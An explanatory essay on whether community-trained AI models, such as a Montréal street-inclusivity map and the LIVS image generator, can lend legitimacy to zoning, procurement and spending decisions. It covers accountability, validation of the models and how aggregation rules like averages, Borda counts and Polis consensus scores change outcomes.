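# Legitimacy and Accountability When Participatory AI Feeds Into Official Decisions

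## What participatory AI is and how it reaches official decisions

In participatory AI, the people affected by an artificial intelligence system take part in its goals, data, training or evaluation. For *Street review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025), twelve Montréal residents scored photographs of 20 streets. A model trained on their scores then rated about 45,000 street images to map the whole city. Suppose a planner with money to rebuild one street used such a map to pick a street with low scores. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) sketches a similar case, in which a borough that cannot afford to repair every intersection commissions an "inclusivity heatmap" to help rank them. The planner's choice would direct public money based on the judgements of a dozen people, and thousands of residents who rated nothing would live with the result. This raises questions of legitimacy, meaning whether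 those residents have good reason to accept the choice, and of accountability, meaning whether anyone has to answer to them for it.

### Building a model and being consulted about one

The label "participatory AI" covers a wide range of practices. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers that used it and interviewed 12 of their authors. They compared why people took part in each project, what was open to discussion, who was involved and how. Most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system and left the key design decisions to the developers. Many researchers had wanted to give participants more say but were limited by time and money, and some resorted to human or algorithmic substitutes for the affected people.

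"Community-trained model" is a narrower term for a model that learns from labels, ratings or choices supplied by members of a community. The Montréal model is one example. If residents debated a system's purpose in a workshop but its training data came from elsewhere, the system is participatory AI but not community-trained. A community can also train a model without having any say in its purpose, which is more troubling.

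An official who consults residents may ignore their opinions, but ratings used for training feed directly into the model, so different ratings would generally produce different scores. This gives people influence over the model, but not power over the decision.

The standard tool for measuring that power is older than the field. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how far citizens determine the end product:

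- **Non-participation:** manipulation and therapy (rungs 1 and 2), where the real aim is to "educate" or "cure" the participants.
- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation (rungs 3 to 5), where people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control (rungs 6 to 8), where citizens can bargain with officials, hold most of the seats or run the programme.

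Arnstein saw some value in consultation. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that those stores also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein objected to consultation on its own, because it carries no assurance that anyone will act on what people say. Arnstein also saw that the choice of questions limits the answers. In survey after survey, mothers in poor neighbourhoods put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most did not know what else they could have asked for, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Someone who scores photographs of streets is in much the same position, because they have no way to say that they would rather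 spend the money on buses.

Raters may therefore stand lower on Arnstein's ladder than their work suggests. A resident can label thousands of images and still be on the fourth rung, while a neighbourhood board that must agree before the city uses the map is at least on the sixth, even if it never saw the training data. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder to AI in four tiers: people as consumers only, control by companies, control by governments, and control by citizens. The top tier includes, for example, cooperative ownership of training data and citizen assemblies that oversee a system's use. A city that owns and runs a resident-trained model remains on the government tier, however many residents did the rating.

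Some evidence suggests that public bodies tend to stop at the lower levels of participation. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, read 22 documents on three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police camera programme in Detroit, and Oakland's ordinance on surveillance technology. They found that agencies recorded what communities told them and then went ahead largely as planned, with Oakland a partial exception. They argue that agencies favour input they can document on their forms, such as attendance and coded comments, over input that does not fit, such as a demand not to deploy the system at all. They picked the cases to show different versions of the problem, so we cannot infer from the study how common it is. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in national AI policy, where the United States, Colombia and Australia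 all informed and consulted the public but did little to involve or empower it.

### Zoning, procurement and rulemaking

Three kinds of official decision matter most here. The details vary by country, and what follows is the usual American pattern.

Zoning law divides a town's land into districts and sets what owners may build in each district and how they may use the land. The elected council normally adopts the zoning map and any changes to it after a planning commission holds a hearing and gives its advice. A separate board, usually appointed, grants variances, which are exceptions for single properties. Rebuilding a street is, strictly speaking, a spending decision, but a map of street quality could just as easily be used in a zoning hearing.

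Procurement is the process by which public bodies buy goods and services. Staff write a specification, companies bid, and a panel scores the bids against published criteria. A purchasing official then awards the contract, often with the council's approval if the sum is large. This matters for participatory AI because the city may buy the model itself. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* that most agencies cannot build AI systems in-house, and they propose writing participation into vendors' contracts, for instance by requiring community workshops. Amsterdam has been testing a procurement strategy that requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens. Without such terms, the purchase can settle what the system measures before residents have any chance to argue about it, a risk that Mushkani also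 raises.

Rulemaking is how agencies make law. A legislature passes a general statute and authorizes an agency to fill in binding details, such as a limit on a pollutant. A federal agency typically publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. The agency's head or the members of a commission make the decision. Courts can review the rule, as they can review zoning and procurement decisions, though the legal tests differ.

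A model's output can enter any of these decisions in four ways. It can set the agenda, as when a map leads staff to look at a street that nobody had complained about. It can serve as evidence alongside traffic counts and testimony. It can be a recommendation, such as a ranked list that officials follow unless they have a reason not to. Or it can be binding, as when the published formula for a tender gives points for a model's score and the panel has to count them.

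An output needs more justification as it moves from agenda to binding result, but in practice these stages blur. Mushkani observes that scores of this kind can become the working reference for meetings and timelines simply because they are easy to compare and rank. Agenda-setting can also do harm, because a street left off the shortlist may never get a hearing, and its residents may have no decision to appeal against.

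### Three parts of legitimacy

Legitimacy gives people good reason to accept a decision, including those who lose by it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (2004) that the exercise of authority needs legitimating when it goes against the preferences or interests of those affected. A democracy can offer an input-oriented argument, which appeals to the people's collective preferences, or an output-oriented one, which appeals to their common interests. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) links the first to Lincoln's government "by the people" and the second to government "for the people".

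Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third part, "throughput", which is how well the governing process works between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether the process is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open. All of this work grew out of arguments about the European Union, but it applies fairly easily to the street map. Input concerns who had a say, both in the ratings and in the choice to use them. Throughput concerns whether outsiders could see how ratings became scores and could object. Output concerns whether the rebuilt street is better for the people who use it.

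Writers on the subject often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that good results compensate for limited participation and popular approval compensates for poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that throughput works differently. A flawless procedure cannot make up for bad results or for leaving people out, but a bad procedure can cast doubt on both the participation and the results. If they are right, a city cannot make up for an unrepresentative map by documenting it well.

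Whether people accept a decision is a separate question. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared voting processes that differed in whether participants could express their views and see how others had voted. Participants' willingness to abide by outcomes depended less on whether they agreed than on whether the decisions felt justified and transparent, and those who could neither express their views nor see others' votes described the process as hollow. But one participant admitted to judging legitimacy by the result: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". A process can also feel justified when it is not, so acceptance is at best weak evidence of legitimacy in the fuller sense.

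### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as formal as a fine or as informal as a ruined reputation. An ombudsman with no power to punish still counts as a forum if its findings can lead to redress. People often use the word much more loosely, for anything good in government.

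Transparency and participation, which cities like to offer, both fall short of this definition of accountability. Publishing the map and its data helps a forum do its work but does not oblige anybody to scrutinise them. Bovens treats participation as input that comes before a decision, whereas accountability in this sense concerns what an actor has already done. Rating photographs does not by itself give residents standing to question the planner later.

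In the street case, the planner and the department that adopted the map are the actors, and the council or a court is the forum. The model cannot be an actor because it has no duties and faces no consequences. The raters cannot be actors either, because they owe no one an explanation for finding a street unwelcoming. So a planner who tells the council that "the residents' model" chose the street has not named anyone who can be held to account. Community organisations are a partial exception. Bovens notes that interest groups may have to account to their own members for the positions they take. A group that recruited the raters could be accountable in this way if its members have some way to question it.

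### Who has the authority to decide

The central difficulty with using community-trained models in official decisions is that taking part in training a model gives people no legal authority, however long they worked or however well the developers treated them. Legal authority comes from election, appointment or a statute that delegates power.

Developers usually test such a model's accuracy by holding back some of the ratings and checking how closely its predictions match them. A close match shows only that the model reproduces its raters' judgements. If they were the wrong people to ask, a more accurate model will reproduce the wrong judgements more closely. This is a concern for street maps because participants with impaired mobility gave the Montréal streets lower inclusivity scores than young men did. The choice of raters is also a separate problem from authority, since a council with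 full legal power to choose the street could still rely on a badly chosen panel, and even a perfectly representative panel would lack that power.

One response is that cities should stop looking to participation for legitimacy. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the call answers no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing governance structures, and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own, and that it is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

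*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs the reasoning behind the claim about legitimation. On this reasoning, participation needs a justification because it is slow and expensive and may produce worse judgements. It would be justified if AI had coercive power, had pervasive effects on people's lives, or involved them in a shared cooperative system. Himmelreich thinks AI by itself meets none of these conditions and is coercive only in sectors that were already coercive, such as public governance. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, which is a kind of coercion, and that one cannot separate a system's effects from those of the society around it.

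Much of this dispute can be set aside for official decisions. Zoning is coercive whether or not anyone consults a model, so both sides should grant that zoning decisions need legitimacy. The charge of duplication is still serious, because elected councils, and the agencies and hearings that operate under law, already exist to settle such matters. Most adults in a borough can vote for its council, while only twelve people rated the photographs. If the council wants to rebuild a different street from the one the map indicates, it is hard to see why the map should take precedence.

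The charge is weaker on two points. First, elections miss some of the people who use the streets, and a deliberate effort can reach them. Mushkani and Koseki, for example, gave priority in recruiting to recent immigrants, among others. Second, a council that votes on a street has probably never examined who did the rating or what they were asked. Existing bodies could supply legitimacy on these points too, but only if someone raises them. Himmelreich's own proposal is similar, since it would improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive side of government instead of widening participation. Other philosophers remain unpersuaded. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) classes eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, while Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups of affected people to hold actual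 decision-making power, including the power to refuse a system outright. The remaining disagreement is whether affected people should share in the decision itself, or whether it is enough that the officials who make it can be held accountable for how they used the model.

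## How residents' judgements are turned into a model

Officials can answer for their use of a model only if someone can explain where its scores came from. The Montréal street map came from a project called Street Review, whose developers have described how they made the map. The same research group also ran LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), in which residents compared computer-generated pictures of public spaces and the researchers used their choices to adjust the image generator. Both projects involved years of work with community organisations, so any weakness in them is likely to appear in hastier projects too.

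### From interviews to a city map

Mushkani and Koseki contacted more than 100 community organisations and interviewed 28 residents for 30 to 90 minutes each. They asked open questions, such as which public spaces people liked least and what makes a street or park work for them. According to Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, the interviews produced more than 600 descriptors, meaning words for what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming. The researchers grouped these into four criteria:

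- **Accessibility:** continuous sidewalks, manageable crossings and routes without barriers.
- **Aesthetics:** cleanliness, greenery and signs of care.
- **Practicality:** legible signs, maintenance and useful amenities.
- **Inclusivity:** feeling safe and accepted, seeing one's culture represented, and a sense that different people belong there.

This grouping limits what the map can show. Nearly a third of what older interviewees said concerned lighting, vehicle speed or traffic signals, yet safety has no score of its own and is only one part of inclusivity, alongside acceptance and cultural representation. A planner therefore cannot use the map to find streets that feel unsafe. LIVS, which the same group built with many of the same methods, made safety a separate criterion.

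The researchers picked the 20 streets to vary in density, income, age and use. They marked three points on each street and photographed each point from two opposing angles, which gave 60 points and 120 photographs. Participants had found that a single photograph left out too much, while 360-degree images looked distorted. The twelve raters, all interviewees, scored every point from 1 to 4 on each criterion. On accessibility, for example, 1 meant "inaccessible" and 4 meant "fully accessible for all users".

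Next, the researchers averaged the scores within six groups: LGBTQ2+ participants, people with impaired mobility, older women, older men, young women and young men. *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports that each group had two people. To get enough training images, the researchers took about 250 frames around each point and gave every frame that point's scores. This produced 15,000 labelled images without collecting any more opinions.

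An existing image-recognition network first labels each pixel, and the researchers keep the labels for sidewalks, buildings, walls, fences, poles, traffic lights, signs, plants and terrain. They discard those for sky, roads, vehicles and people. A smaller network then turns the remaining labels into 28 scores, four for each of the six groups and four for the participants as a whole. To map the city, the researchers ran the model on about 45,000 photographs from Mapillary, a platform where volunteers upload street images, and combined the scores by street segment. One of the resulting maps shows how inclusive the whole city is for people with impaired mobility, based on scores given by two people.

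### What an R² of 0.89 shows

The researchers used 70% of the 60 points to train the model, 15% to check it during development and 15% for the final test. They kept all the frames from each point in the same set. Otherwise the test would have included frames almost identical to those used in training, and the model would have looked better than it was.

They measured its accuracy with R², the coefficient of determination:

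R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the real scores and their average)

A model that always guessed the average score would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. Street Review got 0.91 on the development set and 0.89 on the final test, where its squared errors added up to 11% of those from guessing the average. If the real scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, which is plausible on a four-point scale, the typical error would be about 0.2 points.

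This is good evidence that the model can predict how these twelve people would score similar places in similar photographs. The figure is surprisingly high for a model trained on about 42 places. But the final test covered only nine places (15% of 60), and a different nine might have given a noticeably different result. In the thesis, Mushkani accepts that the number of independent labelled units is 60, not 15,000. He also mentions a stricter test that keeps all the points on a street together, but gives no separate score for it. Without that score, we cannot rule out that the model did well on some test points because it had trained on other points on the same street.

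The bigger problem is that the test photographs came from the researchers' own collection, while the city map relies on Mapillary, so the 0.89 does not measure the map's accuracy. Many Mapillary images are dark, blurred or distorted. Mushkani and Koseki kept these images to cover more kinds of place, and they report that this made some scores inconsistent, particularly in outlying neighbourhoods. Those neighbourhoods also tend to get the lowest scores. Participants did describe poorer infrastructure there, so the low scores may be right, but the published results do not show whether poor photographs also lowered them.

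Inclusivity also seems to be more closely tied to aesthetics in the model's predictions than in the residents' ratings. Correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. In the residents' ratings, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54). In the model's predictions, the figures were 0.51 and 0.64. Some of the gap may arise because the two pairs of figures come from different photographs. Still, an official who uses this map to decide which streets to fund may favour attractive streets over accessible ones more than the residents would have.

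### Scores given alone and after discussion

The twelve raters first scored the streets alone. They then met in three groups of three to five, explained their scores to each other and agreed on collective ones. The collective scores could be quite different from the individual ones. For the inclusivity of Vivian Avenue, the average of the six demographic groups' individual scores was 2.07, and only one of those groups had scored it above 2.0. The score after discussion was 2.6.

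Discussion changed the scores partly because it corrected mistakes. Some people, for instance, had missed a ramp or had not considered how a kerb affects someone in a wheelchair. On Rue de la Commune, some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave accessibility the top score of 4, while wheelchair users gave it 1. People may see the same photograph differently once they hear the reasons for such a gap. Other disagreements remained after discussion because they were about values, which more facts about the street would not settle. LGBTQIA2+ participants often liked lively streets with visible signs of acceptance, while older participants worried about noise and crowding in the same places.

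In Mushkani's thesis, agreement rose on all four criteria after discussion but remained higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven photographs on twelve criteria and showed almost no agreement about which places were inclusive or practical. Agreement may have risen after discussion because people learned something, or because they deferred to a confident speaker at the end of a three-hour session, so the increase does not prove that the later scores were better. Mushkani acknowledges that group dynamics and fatigue could have affected the results, and three groups are too few to tell these explanations apart.

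This is the reasoning behind the term "evidentiary object", which Mushkani introduces in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*. It covers the whole package that reaches a decision-maker: the images, the definitions of the criteria, the procedure for judging, the rule for combining judgements, and the resulting score, map or picture. If any part changes, the evidence changes. Of Vivian Avenue's two scores, 2.07 and 2.6, one summarises what people thought separately and the other records what they could agree on after hearing each other's reasons, so they are not competing estimates of one true value.

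The term is clumsy but useful, because an official who receives only the coloured map has only the last item in the package. The definition oddly omits the raters, although they may count as part of the procedure. With two raters in each demographic group, replacing one could change the evidence as much as rewriting a criterion.

### LIVS and the neutral answers

Street Review predicts how people would judge existing streets. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) concerns pictures of imagined places, like those a city might show residents when consulting them about a new square. The researchers worked with 30 community organisations over two years. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which they and the researchers reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Small groups, each with residents, a computer scientist and an urban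 architect, wrote 440 descriptions of public spaces. A language model wrote about 2,900 more, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL turned the descriptions into pictures.

Eighteen participants then compared the pictures in pairs. They judged each pair on three of the six criteria, picked at random, because people in the trials had found six too tiring. For each criterion, the participant moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle for a neutral answer. After removing quality checks and incomplete answers, the researchers trained the model on 35,510 comparisons.

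They trained the generator with Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts it to favour pictures like the winner of each pair over pictures like the loser more strongly than the original version did. The method needs a winner and a loser for every pair, so the researchers had to reduce three answers to one, which they did by majority. If someone found the left picture safer and more comfortable but the right one more inclusive, the left picture won and the training included no information about the inclusivity problem. The researchers did not use neutral answers in training because those answers didn't give a winner.

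At a later workshop, 25 residents made 2,100 new comparisons between pictures from the tuned generator and pictures from the original. The *LIVS* paper gives the total as 2,200, but its counts add up to 2,100, the figure in Mushkani's later work.

| Residents' answer | Comparisons | Share of all answers | Share of answers that named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned generator better | 700 | 33.3% | 70% |
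| Original generator better | 300 | 14.3% | 30% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% | – |

A city could truthfully say that residents preferred the tuned generator in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference. It would be false to say that "70% of residents preferred it", because the figure is a share of comparisons, not of people. "Preferred in 70% of comparisons" would also be false, because the tuned generator won only a third of all comparisons. The 70% also doesn't show how often residents had a preference. It would be the same if they had chosen the tuned generator seven times, the original three times and neutral 2,090 times.

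The uncertainty is also probably larger than it looks. Mushkani gives a 95% interval of 50.2% to 54.5% for the neutral share, calculated by repeatedly resampling the answers at random. This treats the 2,100 answers as independent, but they all came from the same 25 people in one workshop. The interval does not account for how a different 25 people might have answered.

Mushkani treats neutral answers as a finding, while developers often treat them as a nuisance to reduce with more data. The evidence mostly supports Mushkani. Some neutral answers had technical causes. People gave more of them when the two pictures looked alike or were of poor quality, and fewer when residents had written the descriptions. But Mushkani's thesis reports that for inclusivity and diversity, neutral answers remained common even when the pictures were clear and quite different. Participants said that these qualities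 can depend on subtle or symbolic details that a picture may not show. Other people may have seen a fair trade-off between two acceptable designs, and some may just have been tired. Whichever explanation is right, a city should not use these pictures to settle an argument about inclusivity.

The tuned generator's pictures tended to have clearer walkways and more seating, though ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared only inconsistently. Most participants leaned towards the tuned generator, but two who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference. That is worrying, although two people are too few to prove much. If the pattern held more widely, the tuning would please the people who helped to define "better" but make little difference to everyone else, who are most of the people a city would show the pictures to.

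### What photographs leave out

Both projects rely on images because people can compare them easily and computers can process thousands of them. But many things residents care about do not appear in images. Mushkani lists harassment, policing and cultural markers of belonging among the things that street photographs do not reliably show. A photograph taken at noon cannot show whether women avoid the street at night. It cannot record noise, and it shows ice only if it was taken when there was ice. Visible things can also mean opposite things to different people. Some Street Review participants found police reassuring, while others associated them with discrimination. In LIVS, descriptions that mentioned safety sometimes led the generator to add police or security guards, even though not everyone feels safer around them.

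Street Review also discards the pixels that show people, so the model has no direct information about how busy a street is or who uses it. The model has trouble with small physical details such as tactile paving and kerb quality, which matter a great deal to some of the people the project set out to include.

A less obvious problem arises when raters know the street. Several participants said that their own experience of places affected their scores, which is one reason to ask residents. Suppose a woman gives a street a 1 for inclusivity because men have harassed her there. The model has only the photograph, so it can link her low score only to visible features, such as a blank wall and a narrow sidewalk. It may then give low scores to other streets with those features where no one has been harassed, and high scores to handsome streets where harassment is common.

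Critics had raised a version of this objection before Street Review appeared. In *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues (2024) evaluated computer-vision methods that predict from images how people perceive a city. They concluded that the methods were not yet ready for municipal use because they did not incorporate domain knowledge and relied too heavily on spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data without reflecting a real connection, such as the one between blank walls and harassment.

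Street Review partly answers the complaint about domain knowledge, since residents supplied the descriptors behind the criteria as well as the scores. It does much less about spurious correlations. Mushkani and Koseki tested what the model relies on by shuffling one visual feature at a time and recording how far R² fell. Sidewalks and building frontages mattered most, followed by walls, while plants mattered little, even though participants had reacted strongly to greenery. The test identifies the features the model uses but not whether it is right to use them. Building frontages might matter to people, or they might be more common in the central districts that the raters liked. Mushkani cites the 2024 critique in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* and treats the maps as material to audit and dispute, not as authoritative measurements. That is a reasonable position for a researcher, but a busy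 planning department may soon start treating the maps as authoritative.

### Checks that would strengthen the evidence

The cheapest improvement would be to have people who had no part in the project score the nine test points, then compare their scores with the model's and with those of the original twelve raters. If two panels of older women differ by half a point, it hardly matters that the model comes within 0.2 points of one of them. Each demographic group would need many more than two people. A city would also want to hear from residents whom the project deliberately left out. Mushkani and colleagues recruited no comparison group from the majority population in *Negotiative Alignment* because they wanted to study people whose views tend to disappear in averages. That makes sense for their research, but a council that spends everyone's money needs to know where the two groups differ.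 LIVS needs the same check, with residents who did not attend the workshops and do not know which generator made which picture.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind may not be enough. *Wildly Efficient* looked at how much data a model needs to predict the perceptions of a particular demographic group. Predictions improved steadily with more labels for some kinds of judgement but fluctuated for others. For the latter, it recommends giving raters clearer guidance or choosing the images more deliberately. Inclusivity seems likely to need these measures, given how little people in Montréal agreed about it.

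The model also needs a test in new districts. The researchers could hold back whole streets, or preferably whole boroughs, and ask residents there to score the Mapillary photographs that the map uses. They should include many dark and blurred photographs from outlying neighbourhoods, where the errors are probably largest. The result might well be lower than 0.89, but it would apply to the map that officials use.

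Site visits would test whether residents judge streets the same way they judge photographs of them. Mushkani says in the thesis that planners need field validation before they use the maps for decisions. Residents could visit streets with high, middling and low predicted scores, without knowing which was which, by day, after dark and at least once in winter. If their scores on the street match the scores they give to photographs but not the model's predictions, the model needs work. If their scores on the street differ from their own scores for the photographs, a better model will not help, because photographs were the wrong thing to rate. Mushkani and Koseki cite research in Stockholm that gives some reason to expect such a difference, since safety predictions made from images diverged from what residents said in neighbourhood surveys. Residents may not encounter harassment during a site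 visit, so a city would do better to ask people directly where it happens.

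## How ratings, votes and written comments are combined

To decide which street to repair first, a city needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one score, ranking or summary. Better photographs and more raters would give the city more information about what each resident thinks, but it would still need a rule to combine their views. The choice of rule is more than a technical detail for the developers, because a different rule can reverse the result even if nobody changes their mind.

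### Averages and the worst-off group

Suppose ten residents rate two streets from 1 (bad) to 4 (good), and the city can afford to repair only the worse one. The seven who walk give street A a 4, and the three who use wheelchairs give it a 1. All ten give street B a 3.

| Rule | Street A | Street B | Repaired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten ratings | 3.1 | 3.0 | B |
| Middle rating (median) | 4 | 3 | B |
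| Average of the two groups' averages | 2.5 | 3.0 | A |
| Score from the worst-served group | 1 | 3 | A |

The average puts B only a tenth of a point ahead, although nobody has a serious complaint about B and three people can barely use A. More data would not show which rule is right, because the rules reflect different views about how far good experiences for many people can make up for a terrible one for a few. Choosing between them is therefore a political decision, which determines who gets the money.

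The average also depends on who turned up. If a fourth wheelchair user had come in place of one walker, A's average would have been 2.8 and the city would have repaired A first. Whoever recruits the raters therefore influences the decision. Averaging the groups' averages removes this problem, but gives three wheelchair users as much weight as seven walkers.

Looking only at the worst-served group has problems too. If each group has two members, as in Street Review, the lowest score may depend on one person's mood that day. The lowest score also tends to fall as a city defines more groups. Someone has to decide which groups count. Wheelchair users surely do, but cyclists and shopkeepers might want to be included. The rule also doesn't account for how many people are affected, so a city following it could spend its whole budget on a street that few people use.

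The best rule for combining ratings probably depends on the criterion. If wheelchair users cannot get into a street, it makes little sense to offset their low ratings with high ones from people who can walk there. For aesthetics, an average seems fine. A city with money for several projects can also choose them together instead of deciding on each one separately. The method of equal shares, which *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) extends, in effect gives each voter an equal part of the budget, so a minority can get some of its projects funded even if it would lose every separate vote.

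### WeBuildAI and the Borda count

In these examples residents supply the ratings, but somebody else picks the rule. An early project tried to give the people affected a say in both. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity was not making official decisions, but it faced a similar conflict. Donors tended to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient could mean passing over those in greater need.

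The 23 participants were three employees, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. In a one-hour session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two made-up recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and several other factors. From the answers, the researchers trained a personal model for each participant, which gives every factor a weight and adds up the results:

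score of a recipient = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + …

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose whether those rules or the trained model represented them better. Ten chose the model and five chose their rules. One man chose his rules because he thought policy should come from principles, not case-by-case reactions, even though the rules predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the model predicted 90%. An employee favoured short journeys when comparing recipients but put more weight on income and poverty when writing rules, so her policy depended on how the researchers asked for it, even before anyone combined it with other people's.

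When a donation comes in, every personal model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* options, the option in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the most points overall wins. In the paper's example, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3 and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins.

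The Borda count rewards options that many people place near the top, which suits a charity looking for broadly acceptable choices. But whoever draws up the shortlist can affect the winner. In the same example, a and b tie with one point each if c is removed, so including c decided between them even though nobody ranked it first.

The participants also debated how much each group's vote should count, and all but one wanted the weights to depend on people's roles. Lee and colleagues report that the suggested weights averaged 46% for the charity's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. The researchers split each group's votes equally among its members, which gave each employee about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation 3. They gave no votes to the people who ate the food, because those people generally knew nothing about how it reached them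 and the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. These reasons are understandable, but a city would find it hard to justify calling a model a "residents' model" if its own planners had 46% of the votes.

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The algorithm spread donations more evenly, reducing the Gini index from 68 to 42, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. It also sent more food to poorer areas. The median poverty rate in the recipients' areas was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% under the staff's choices, and the median distance was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

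This was a simulation, so no volunteer had to accept the new trips. Choosing recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index to 32, so greater equality alone is not evidence for the participants' rule. The results on poverty and distance are stronger evidence, but the researchers did not compare the algorithm with a formula of their own, which might have done just as well and would not have required a year of meetings.

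The design still attracts interest. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote as one way to govern systems built from many contributors' models, but does not try it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reuses the food-charity choices. That data is not public, so it was used with the original researchers' permission. Restricted access may be acceptable for research at a charity, but residents who lose out from an official ranking would have good reason to want the data.

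### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis is an open-source platform where participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. It sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote and looks for statements that all the groups support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the measure as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". For each group, the formula estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

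group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

Adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes keeps a handful of votes from producing extreme scores. With no votes, the group's estimated rate of agreement is one half. If two people vote and both agree, it is three quarters rather than one.

Suppose 100 residents form a group of 80 and a group of 20. In the larger group, 70 people agree with "Ban cars from the street" and 50 agree with "Widen the sidewalks." In the smaller group, 5 agree with the first statement and 14 with the second.

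- **Ban cars:** (71 ÷ 82) × (6 ÷ 22) = 0.866 × 0.273 ≈ 0.24
- **Widen the sidewalks:** (51 ÷ 82) × (15 ÷ 22) = 0.622 × 0.682 ≈ 0.42

The car ban wins a plain count by 75 to 64, while Polis ranks the wider sidewalks higher. The Polis formula is useful for finding a proposal most people can live with, but it also lets a small group block something a large majority wants. It works the same way whether that group is disabled residents defending access or drivers defending parking spaces.

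Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which is similar to looking at the worst-served group in the street example. Researchers call both methods "bridging", but Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that they can rank statements differently. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them support a statement. If 60% of each group supports it, Polis's product is 0.36 (leaving out the extra 1 and 2). If everyone in the smaller group supports it but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the product rises to 0.43. Polis would therefore rank the second statement higher, although most of the larger group did not support it, while Remesh would rank the first higher. *Community by Design* (2025) says that Polis's product captures a crucial goal but is "largely ad hoc".

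The results also depend on how the software draws the groups. Polis fills in missing votes, places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and groups people who are close together. Its makers, The Computational Democracy Project, acknowledge in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to do this. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) notes that in some bridging methods organisers fix the groups in advance, while in others software finds them. If the wheelchair users on street A vote like their neighbours on most subjects, Polis may scatter them among larger groups, and their objection to the street will hardly affect the score.

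Blair and colleagues tested the Polis measure on approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, in which people could support as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist, was approved by 47% of voters but ranked 11th on the measure because of how the software had grouped the voters.

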